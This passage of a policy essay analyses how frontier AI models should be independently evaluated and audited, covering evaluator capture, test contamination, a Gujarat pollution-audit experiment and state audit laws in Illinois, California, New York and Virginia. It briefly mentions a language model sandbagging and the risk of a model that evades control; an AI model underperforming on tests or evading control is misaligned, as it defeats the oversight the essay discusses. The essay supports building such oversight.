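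- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, apart from a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and funding should continue in such cases.
- Evaluators should have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

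The signatories include Bogen and Miles Brundage, so some of the people who most want deep access also want more than one evaluator. Anthropic's proposed rules, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, would require a developer to engage "at least one" evaluator. If regulators adopted that minimum, a developer could meet it with a single friendly evaluator.

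The letter's demand is expensive, however. Two AAL-2 audits would cost at least $2 million by the earlier estimate, and every extra team needs access to sensitive systems. Developers could reduce the overlap by giving evaluators different subjects, such as biology and computer security. That would bring varied expertise, but each subject would have only one reviewer, without the redundancy in the example. Evaluators would need at least some overlapping work to catch one another's mistakes.

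### When the use decides the harm

A common objection to pooled evaluation is that much of the harm from AI depends on where people use it. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests reveal little about how AI performs in the real world or how its effects differ between groups of people. They prefer continuing evaluation with a basis in law.

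*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a framework for assessing both how an organisation builds an AI system and what results the system gets, at every stage and with the people concerned. The researchers tried it on two specific uses and found problems particular to each, which a central evaluator testing the underlying model would have had little chance of finding. Two trials can't show how often such problems occur, but they give some idea of what local evaluation can add.

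Supporters of pooling can reply that a central evaluator would do only the common part of the review. An improvement to the model also reaches every product built on it, as Brundage and colleagues point out. The reply is sound as long as customers keep doing their part, but the hospital might see a strong central certificate, assume somebody has already tested the summaries, and cancel the trial on its wards. A central evaluator could reduce this danger by listing on the certificate the tests that customers still need to run.

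Developers' priorities could also narrow what a common evaluator examines. According to Broadband Breakfast, CDT notes that most industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. For example, an evaluator that is excellent at finding cyberattack skills would do little to help a job applicant whom a recruiting tool unfairly ranks last.

### Training to a common test

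If every authority relies on one set of tests, a developer has a strong incentive to train its model to pass them. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions about bank fees wrong, and the common test has 1,000 such questions and a 5% error limit. If the developer has trained the model to memorise the answers to 600 of them, it will make about 40 mistakes on the other 400 and pass with a measured error rate of about 4%, although customers will still get one wrong answer in ten.

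A developer can obtain test questions without stealing them, because an evaluator that tests a model on the developer's own servers sends the questions there, and the developer may keep them. A shared test would be exposed this way with every new model from every developer, so its questions would leak faster than those of a small regulator that tests one product a year.

Brundage and colleagues propose several defences. Developers should promise not to view, keep or train on test questions without permission. Evaluators can plant distinctive "canary" data in a test and later check whether a model has learned it, or run tests in a secure environment that the developer can't observe. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software meant to protect both the evaluator's questions and the developer's model in this way, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

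Separate evaluators have an advantage if they write their own tests, because a model trained on one evaluator's questions will still be tested on the others'. But many weak evaluators can't afford this and use public benchmarks, which developers can read before training. A rich central evaluator could afford to write new private questions for each model and hire outside teams to write some of them independently. On this point, pooling money and using several test writers looks better than either a single official test or a dozen reviewers using the same public benchmark.

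Keeping the test questions secret makes the evaluator harder to check, because outsiders can't tell whether the questions are any good. At least one other qualified team should therefore have access to them.

### Expertise in every sector

The California Chamber of Commerce has made a different objection in response to a state bill, SB 813. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2026 would create a seven-member commission to write standards for AI auditors. Its members would be two business representatives, an academic expert on AI safety, a civil society representative, a workers' representative, the Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board.

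The Chamber argued that AI is used in fields as different as health care, finance and transport, and that "no seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" to judge standards for all of them. Established standards organisations, by contrast, bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The committee's analysis took the point seriously and suggested either giving the commission more staff from its parent agency or having working groups develop individual standards and recommend them to the full commission.

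Working groups would answer part of the objection. The seven members would not have to know how to test a medical summariser if doctors and engineers wrote that standard. They would still have to approve work that most of them couldn't judge, and would probably depend heavily on their staff. The objection also matters less because auditors, not the commission, would evaluate the models, and an auditor could specialise in one sector.

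Separate regulators have the opposite weakness, since an insurance department may have nobody who can tell whether a language model is sandbagging.

The Chamber's preferred route also has a drawback. In their letter against the earlier audit bill, the Chamber and its allies complained that AI auditors had no comprehensive standards to follow. The commission would fill that gap. Standards organisations could fill it with more expertise, but perhaps not soon, judging by the delays to the standards for the EU's AI Act.

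## Whether a shared evaluator is easier to capture

The standards organisations that the California Chamber of Commerce prefers draw many of their experts from the companies that will have to meet the standards. These experts know the subject, but their employers have a stake in what they write. An evaluator or regulator is captured when it bends towards the interests of the companies it should be checking. Critics of a shared evaluator for AI use "capture" for at least four different problems, and sharing an evaluator makes some of them worse and others better.

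### Four kinds of capture

An evaluator may go easy on a client that pays it, and the client's ability to leave matters more than how much it pays. An auditor that gets a third of its income from one developer has a strong reason to soften a harsh report if that developer could hire a rival next year. A single shared evaluator is under less of this pressure because the developer cannot switch to another. The pressure grows if authorities accept reports from several competing auditors, because the developer can then switch without losing customers.

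The industry may also steer an evaluator from inside by supplying its staff, board members or budget. Many of the few people who understand the most advanced models have worked for a developer or hope to. In April 2026 the Trump administration dropped a plan to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Such an appointment wouldn't prove capture, since an evaluator without any former insiders would struggle to know where to look for problems. But sharing an evaluator makes capture more harmful, because one director friendly to the industry could soften the reviews every authority relies on, while a friendly official in a state insurance department would affect only insurance in that state.

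Regulators that rely on someone else's tests may become unable to judge them, even if the evaluator is honest. A regulator that doesn't test models has little reason to employ people who can, and after a few years nobody there may be able to tell a careful report from a careless one. It also can't easily dismiss the evaluator, because nobody else could do the work. The US aviation regulator was in a similar position when it relied on Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX. Sharing an evaluator clearly increases this danger. Most authorities may never acquire much skill in evaluating AI. They have little now because no institution has evaluated frontier models at scale, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

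Large companies may also shape a standard so that smaller rivals struggle to meet it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process. There is a precedent in privacy law. According to Gizmodo, technology companies successfully lobbied in the early 2020s for state laws that the industry had approved.

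Sharing an evaluator could make capture easier or harder. A single standard lets large companies focus their lobbying in one place, but it also saves small vendors from paying for a different review in every market that requires one.

### One target or several to choose from

The argument against a single evaluator has four premises:

1. A developer that wants lenient reviews has to spend money and effort on getting them, for instance by hiring the evaluator's staff or lobbying for friendly leaders.
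2. If several authorities review the developer separately, it has to do this several times. With a shared evaluator it has to do it once.
3. Every authority acts on the shared evaluator's finding, so winning it over is worth more.
4. Nobody else examines the developer closely, so nobody can expose a lenient finding.

On this view a single evaluator is more likely to give in, and the damage is greater when it does.

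The opposing argument concerns several evaluators that compete for clients:

1. The developer chooses and pays its evaluator.
2. Approval from any one of them satisfies every authority.
3. Some evaluators are milder than others, and developers can find out which.
4. Strict evaluators lose clients until they relax or close.

The result would be a market in which every certificate means only what the mildest evaluator requires.

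The weakest premise in the argument against a single evaluator is the second, that one office is easier to win over than several. One office may be harder to win over if it has a secure budget, many experts on staff and journalists watching it, while a small regulator may have two people who understand AI. The premise that a single evaluator's errors reach further is much harder to dispute. In the argument against competing evaluators, the premise that strict evaluators lose clients fails if enough customers insist on a strict one. The first two premises of that argument describe features of a scheme's design that lawmakers could change.

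Letting developers choose their evaluator may make it much easier for them to get a lenient one. As a rough calculation, suppose each of five competing evaluators has a 10% chance of having become lenient, independently of the others, and developers know which ones have and can choose among them. The probability that at least one is lenient is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A single evaluator would have to be about four times as easy to capture as each competitor to do as badly. That is possible, because developers would put much more effort into capturing it. But if a third party assigned one of the five at random, a developer's chance of getting a lenient evaluator would fall to 10%, and the evaluator's leniency would benefit only the developers assigned to it.

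One argument is therefore an objection to having a single evaluator, and the other is mainly an objection to letting the client choose its evaluator. A scheme can take that choice away from the client and still have several evaluators.

### Credit rating agencies before 2008

The best-known example of clients shopping for a lenient evaluator is credit ratings, which are agencies' opinions of how likely borrowers are to repay a debt. From the 1970s, US regulators used recognised agencies' ratings in their rules, such as those on how much capital a brokerage had to hold against its bonds. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch produced most of the ratings, and the issuers of the debt paid them.

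Before 2008, a bank that had bundled home loans into a security could show the deal to several rating agencies, compare their preliminary ratings and use the ones it liked. An agency that asked for more protection for investors risked losing the fee. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

Not all of this was capture. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and an agency without rivals could have made the same mistake. But two studies cited in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggest that commercial pressure contributed. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged bundles of debt more accurately than the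 more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Issuers shopped for ratings among only three large agencies, so having a small number of AI evaluators would not prevent shopping either. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. An agency could then earn something from a deal even if the issuer disliked its rating, but the issuer still chose which agencies to approach.

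### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her co-authors tested a more thorough reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential there have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board.

The system already had several safeguards, but they did not work. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and the board could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

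The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
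3. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

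Near the end, the researchers also ordered back-checks at a sample of the other plants, which still chose and paid their own auditors. For particles in chimney gases, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The table compares the two groups. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
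|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings wrongly reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors at the reformed plants still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the pool paid them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

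Pollution was also lower at the reformed plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had reason to worry about honest reports, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of plants had lost their water or electricity as a punishment.

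The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had some effect of its own. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could still take side payments even if they were paid more. Back-checks without random assignment would still let auditors who want more work benefit from a reputation for leniency.

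### What carries over to AI

The same auditors reported more honestly when the client no longer hired or paid them. This probably also holds for AI auditors. The whole reform would be practical for ordinary AI products, such as recruiting tools and customer-service chatbots, if many vendors needed audits and many firms could do them. A regulator could assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and repeat one audit in five.

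The most advanced models are a harder case because there are few developers and few evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only three evaluators were qualified to examine frontier developers, the same three would keep examining each developer, and each evaluator would know it would soon need that developer's cooperation again. Random assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing a harsh evaluator, but it would do less to stop the two from doing each other favours over time.

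Back-checks would also be harder for AI. Gujarat could use engineering colleges, which had experienced staff and never audited the plants in the experiment. Few expert AI teams are available for this work, although government institutes could do some of it. A 20% sample soon reveals which auditors are biased when there are hundreds of plants, but with five developers it would cover only one audit.

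Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. The auditors and the colleges used the same methods, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. When three government institutes tested the same language model, the scores they measured on one test differed by almost ten points, for legitimate reasons. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with a back-check, they might learn to copy the checker's method and stop looking for anything else.

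The plants cleaned up because the board punished them, so truthful reports about a frontier developer might change little if no authority could act on them.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

A neutral body could choose the evaluator. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an industry fee, that would accredit auditors, oversee them directly and assign them to audits. This closely resembles the Gujarat reform, but the fee would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could stop paying unless the law or its customers required it to take part. The clearinghouse would also become the single target for capture, because whoever controlled it could send the mildest auditors to favoured companies. A public random draw would reduce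 that risk. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence, which is partly why they want private auditors to do the testing.

Pooled funding breaks the link between an evaluator's income and any one client. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) calls on governments and industry to ensure that qualified evaluators have funding, and a common fund would be the obvious way to do it. Tech Policy Press has published a plan for such a fund, which an independent nonprofit would run, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. Its weakness is that a handful of companies would supply most of the money. If four developers paid equal shares and one left in protest at a report, the fund would lose a quarter of its income. The plan also gives the industry a say in who qualifies as an independent assessor.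 A compulsory fee would be safer. Medical device makers, for example, can't withhold their FDA fees if they dislike a reviewer.

Publishing reports lets outsiders notice an evaluator that always finds nothing wrong. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces Anthropic's proposed terms, under which the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. The review would cover whether the developer had good reason to remove passages from the public version, and whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim. This is a strong provision, but outsiders still couldn't see the confidential evidence, and few could tell whether a favourable review was lazy. An evaluator that wants to be hired again can also soften its criticism.

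Rotating evaluators limits how close each one can get to a client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, testified for compulsory rotation of companies' auditors when Congress was preparing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress left it out. Gujarat had compulsory rotation and still got false reports, probably because plants could choose a lenient successor. For frontier AI, rotation is also slow, since a deep audit takes months and each new evaluator has to learn how the developer works.

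Governments could retest some models themselves, as the engineering colleges did with pollution. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department announced agreements in May 2026 to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A government tester doesn't depend on fees and keeps some expertise in government, so retesting helps most when regulators can't judge an evaluator's work. Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the department's testers as a trusted resource for leading American developers. That trust helps the testers get access to models, though it could also make them reluctant to offend developers.

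Politicians can also put pressure on government testers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department centre, which is meant to be independent, were asked to report informally to a White House office. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes criticism of federal agencies for revealing very little about how they test frontier models. The group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says the pages reveal very little of the policy. White House pressure isn't capture by the industry, but if the tests are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials are favouring one developer. A single government tester with no obligation to publish would be a poor check on private evaluators.

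Liability would make evaluators pay for careless work. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, suggests that healthy independent evaluation may depend partly on auditors' exposure to liability. But courts act only after someone is harmed, and they may disagree about what an evaluator should have noticed, as they did after the PIP breast implant fraud. Many AI evaluators are small nonprofits that could not pay damages for a large disaster, and they might refuse to examine the riskiest models if the law made them fully liable. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting evaluators who act in good faith and follow established best practices.

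The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government would withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients kept missing the target. Fathom, which sponsors California's SB 813, describes a similar system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. In its version, AI companies would opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

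This lets vendors shop for a lenient regulator again, so the government has to notice when a private regulator is too lenient. It can do that for frequent harms. If a chatbot misstates 2% of bank fees and the limit is 1%, a few thousand test questions will show it. But a careless regulator could have a perfect record for years on rare disasters, such as a model helping with a major cyberattack. Regulatory markets therefore suit common errors much better than catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of many people who want frontier audits.

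Brundage and colleagues also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since 2002. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. NTIA considers the financial system's mix of private standard-setting and public oversight relatively effective, though it acknowledges criticism. Someone would still have to keep the nonprofit independent. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors. The same rules would make sense for the nonprofit, but they would shrink the already small pool of experts.

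### The dispute over Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require outside testing of frontier models. In June 2026 he compared the models to aircraft and argued that the authorities should be able to block or reverse a release if a model fails testing. He published a longer plan on 30 November. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) lists its five parts, some of which Anthropic already follows voluntarily: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

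David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI "czar" and still advises him, called the November plan regulatory capture. He has made this accusation since October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports. He argues that frightening Congress into strict rules would harm start-ups and protect companies that can afford to comply.

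Compliance costs do weigh more on small companies. A $500,000 audit would take 10% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $5 million, and 0.001% if it earns $50 billion. Sacks also objected in October 2026 to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as a frontier model. As computing gets cheaper, start-ups would eventually cross that threshold. But Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Lawmakers could meet much of this objection by raising the threshold over time or exempting companies with low revenue.

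Amodei replied to the general charge on X in 2026, calling the equation of regulation with capture "an overly simplified picture of the world" and pointing out that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that are not at the frontier. His November plan would also restrict Anthropic, since the government could block its training runs and the company would have to wait before using a much stronger model in its own research. Fortune (2026) adds that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

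According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. This would avoid creating a central evaluator for anyone to capture, but people would have to prove in court, after the harm, that a particular model caused it. Sacks also has his own interests. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raises the question of whether he was being hypocritical, since he and other members of the White House's AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley firms. Both sides spend money on politics. Gizmodo reports that by autumn 2025 Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into political groups promoting AI, while Anthropic was paying for its own lobbying.

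Some critics of Anthropic want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI compares regulation to sport, where the referee must be separate from the players. They have a good point. Frontier models may need compulsory testing even if the companies asking for it would profit, and Congress can adopt the requirement without adopting the companies' wording.

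Anthropic's June framework would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer or major conflicts of interest, but it seems to leave the choice of evaluator with the developer. That is a more serious weakness than the burden on start-ups, where Sacks' criticism concentrates, because lawmakers can fix the burden by adjusting a threshold, while the choice of evaluator affects every audit. Congress could instead have a clearinghouse assign the evaluators. Anthropic's motives are difficult to establish, but its response to that amendment would be better evidence of them than anything either side has said so far.

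## State audit laws and the prospect of one audit for several states

Congress has not required frontier developers to hire outside evaluators, so state legislatures have begun to decide who picks the evaluator and who reads its report. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits. California passed two laws about auditors in September. New York's law does not require audits, but a pending bill would. Virginia has ordered a study.

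The frontier laws of Illinois, California and New York place their main duties on the same companies, which the statutes call "large frontier developers". These companies have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 but is not in the table because it requires no audit.

| Law | Who is covered | Audit required? | Who may do it | Who sees the report | Date |
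|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes, every year | A competent firm that the developer picks, with no financial interest on either side | The public and state officials see a redacted copy | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Evaluators that want the state's designation | No | Designation as an IVO is optional | No rule | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
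| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling AI audits for compliance with state law | No | Registered auditors only | The client | From 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | No | No rule | No rule | 1 January 2027 |
| New York S10373 (bill) | Large frontier developers | Yes, every year | A firm that the developer picks; from 2029 the state must have accredited it | The public sees the auditor's summary; officials can inspect the full report | Thirty days after enactment, but not before January 2027 |
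| Virginia SB 384 | Nobody yet | No | The study considers licensing | No rule | Study due 1 November 2026 |

### What Illinois will audit

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. From 2028, an auditor must report each year on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls.

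The audit mostly checks whether the developer does what it promised. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must address but lets the developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer with lax thresholds could keep to them and get a clean report. The report would not help the hospital judge its note summaries.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor and can pick another one the next year, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could before the experiment there. Illinois doesn't accredit auditors, so the developer is also the first to judge whether a firm has the competence the Act requires. To take that choice away from developers, lawmakers could have the state assign auditors and pay them through a compulsory fee, like the one that already makes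 large developers share the state's cost of administering the Act.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. State officials also get the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Act gives them no explicit right to the full report. The drafters evidently thought officials might obtain full reports anyway, because the Act exempts any they hold from public-records requests.

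The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practices. Audits are largely meant to expose such gaps, but the risk of regulators using the report is also a reason a developer might redact heavily or prefer an auditor who writes little down.

### How California's SB 813 changed

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, early versions of a 2025 law on companion chatbots, a bill on AI in health care, and SB 53 all required AI audits, but the requirements were later dropped from all three. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for who may audit, by what standards, and with what accountability. SB 813 was meant to provide that framework.

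The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models legal protection in injury lawsuits. This protection would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. It would also have made a lenient certificate very valuable, because developers would have chosen their own certifiers, and the certificate would have weakened injured people's claims even if the certifier had missed the flaw that hurt them.

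By July 2026 the bill no longer included that protection. It proposed a commission that would have written two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceed it. IVOs would have specialised in the higher tier. Several AI safety groups supported Fathom, the bill's sponsor. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill. It argued that a Californian definition of "substantially exceeds" would add to a patchwork that already included an Ohio proposal and a Connecticut pilot, and that California was negotiating separate audit rules for chatbots at the same time.

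The California Chamber of Commerce doubted the commissioners' expertise and asked whether the standards would go through the state's ordinary rulemaking process, with public comment and judicial review. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, offered to support the bill if the legislature could make some of the appointments it gave to the governor.

The final version has no commission and no tiers. Instead, the Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's administration, will designate IVOs. The Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and the final one by 37 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September together with AB 1405 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Dropping the commission and tiers met TechNet's main complaint, since California no longer writes its own definition of a very safe system,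 but it removed the common standard that would have made different IVOs' findings comparable.

### What SB 813 says now

SB 813, as enacted, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so designation is close to accreditation. Two designated IVOs could test the same bank chatbot differently and reach opposite conclusions.

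The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which the IVOs may later audit.

No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California. A company that does hire one may pay "reasonable market rates" but can't make the payment, or its size, depend on the findings. This rule would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but not from hiring a more lenient IVO the next year.

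Only the clause on lawsuits remains from the 2025 bargain. If a model harms someone who then sues, an audit of the model under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if a bank's chatbot gives a customer disastrous advice and the customer sues the vendor, the vendor could present a recent audit to the jury as evidence of care, and the customer could reply that the auditor never tested that kind of question. The customer might also use the audit against the vendor if the auditor had warned of the problem and the vendor did nothing.

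However, it isn't clear which standards count. The agency no longer writes standards, and the law mentions them mainly as something the agency and its working groups identify while drawing up criteria, so courts may have to settle the question.

SB 813 also directs the agency to limit duplicated work by accepting audits and reports prepared under substantially similar requirements, if they satisfy the Californian ones. The clause covers only "the requirements of this section", which is about how evaluators become IVOs. That section does not require developers to submit audits, so there is no audit requirement for an Illinois audit to satisfy. As the law stands, the clause would mostly help an evaluator that has already proved its competence elsewhere. It would matter more if California later required audits and copied the wording.

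AB 1405 regulates the people who sell audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must set up a public registry and that, from 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct through the registry. Accountants are exempt from some of the rules because their own licensing board supervises them.

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply to the developer days later. Unless another rule applies, this is a serious weakness, because the same few people are qualified to audit developers and to work for them.

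Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the Californian laws are a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". For now, California will have a list of registered auditors but little legal demand for them, while Illinois will require audits but have no such list.

### New York's bill and Virginia's study

New York's bill S10373 would amend the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI developers (New York State Senate, 2026). Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in May 2026. If the legislature doesn't pass it before its term ends on 31 December, a sponsor will have to introduce it again.

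The bill has stricter disclosure rules than the Illinois Act. State officials could inspect the unredacted report on request. The auditor, whom the bill calls a verifier, would publish its own summary, whereas in Illinois the developer writes the summary. The verifier would also judge whether the developer lawfully redacted its published safety documents, and whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk contradicted the audit's findings.

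Until 2029, the developer could hire any verifier with no financial stake in the developer. After that, it would still choose its verifier, but only from those the state had accredited. The office that administers the RAISE Act could withdraw accreditation and require a verifier's staff to wait before working for a frontier developer.

Virginia's original bill would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs (Virginia Public Access Project, *SB384*, 2026). The law that passed only orders the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a committee of legislators, to study the idea (Virginia General Assembly, *Chapter 426*). The commission must consider whether anyone can measure the risks of AI, what other states do, and what a licensing scheme would cost. The two chambers approved the law by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0 (Fathom, 2026). The study's budget is $25,000 (Virginia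 General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026), less than a tenth of what Brundage and colleagues estimate the most limited frontier audit would cost.

It is unclear what the commission has recommended. Its report was due on 1 November, but the last meeting of the year listed by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (2026) was on 4 November. Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, suggested on 28 October in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that Virginia could be considering a licensing bill in early 2027. Kutner (2026) reports in *Delegate* that Cliff Hayes, the delegate who sponsored the House version of the study, says Virginia will regulate AI in 2027. Hayes said this when a different commission, which audits state programmes, made its own recommendations on AI.

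### Whether one audit could serve three states

Under current law, a large frontier developer that sells one model in Illinois, California and New York must arrange only one audit, for Illinois, so sharing an audit among the states would save nothing.

If New York passes S10373, the developer will need an audit there too. Suppose it also wants an audit of its compliance with SB 53, in case someone sues it in California, and hires one firm in 2029 to do all the audits.

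Most of the audit work would be the same for all three states. The developer can publish one framework, and an auditor needs to check only once whether staff followed it. Illinois would also need an assessment of internal controls, and New York would need an account of where the framework is too vague to audit, but a single report could contain both.

An auditor working under both states' laws would sometimes have to draw two conclusions from one investigation. Suppose a developer announced that it had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, and the auditor discovers that a team skipped one of the tests without telling the executives. The developer may not have broken Illinois law, which excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but New York's verifier would still have to report that the statement doesn't match the findings.

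The states also use different standards for the auditor's work. Illinois asks for "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing, along with best practices, which nobody has agreed on for frontier AI. New York's office would write rules on how much access the verifier gets and what its report contains. A California IVO would use the methods described in its application. As written, these standards don't contradict one another, so a careful firm could follow the strictest rule on each point. "Substantially complied" is the hardest phrase to use in a shared audit, because an auditor could list three failures to follow the framework for New York and still conclude that the developer had substantially complied in Illinois.

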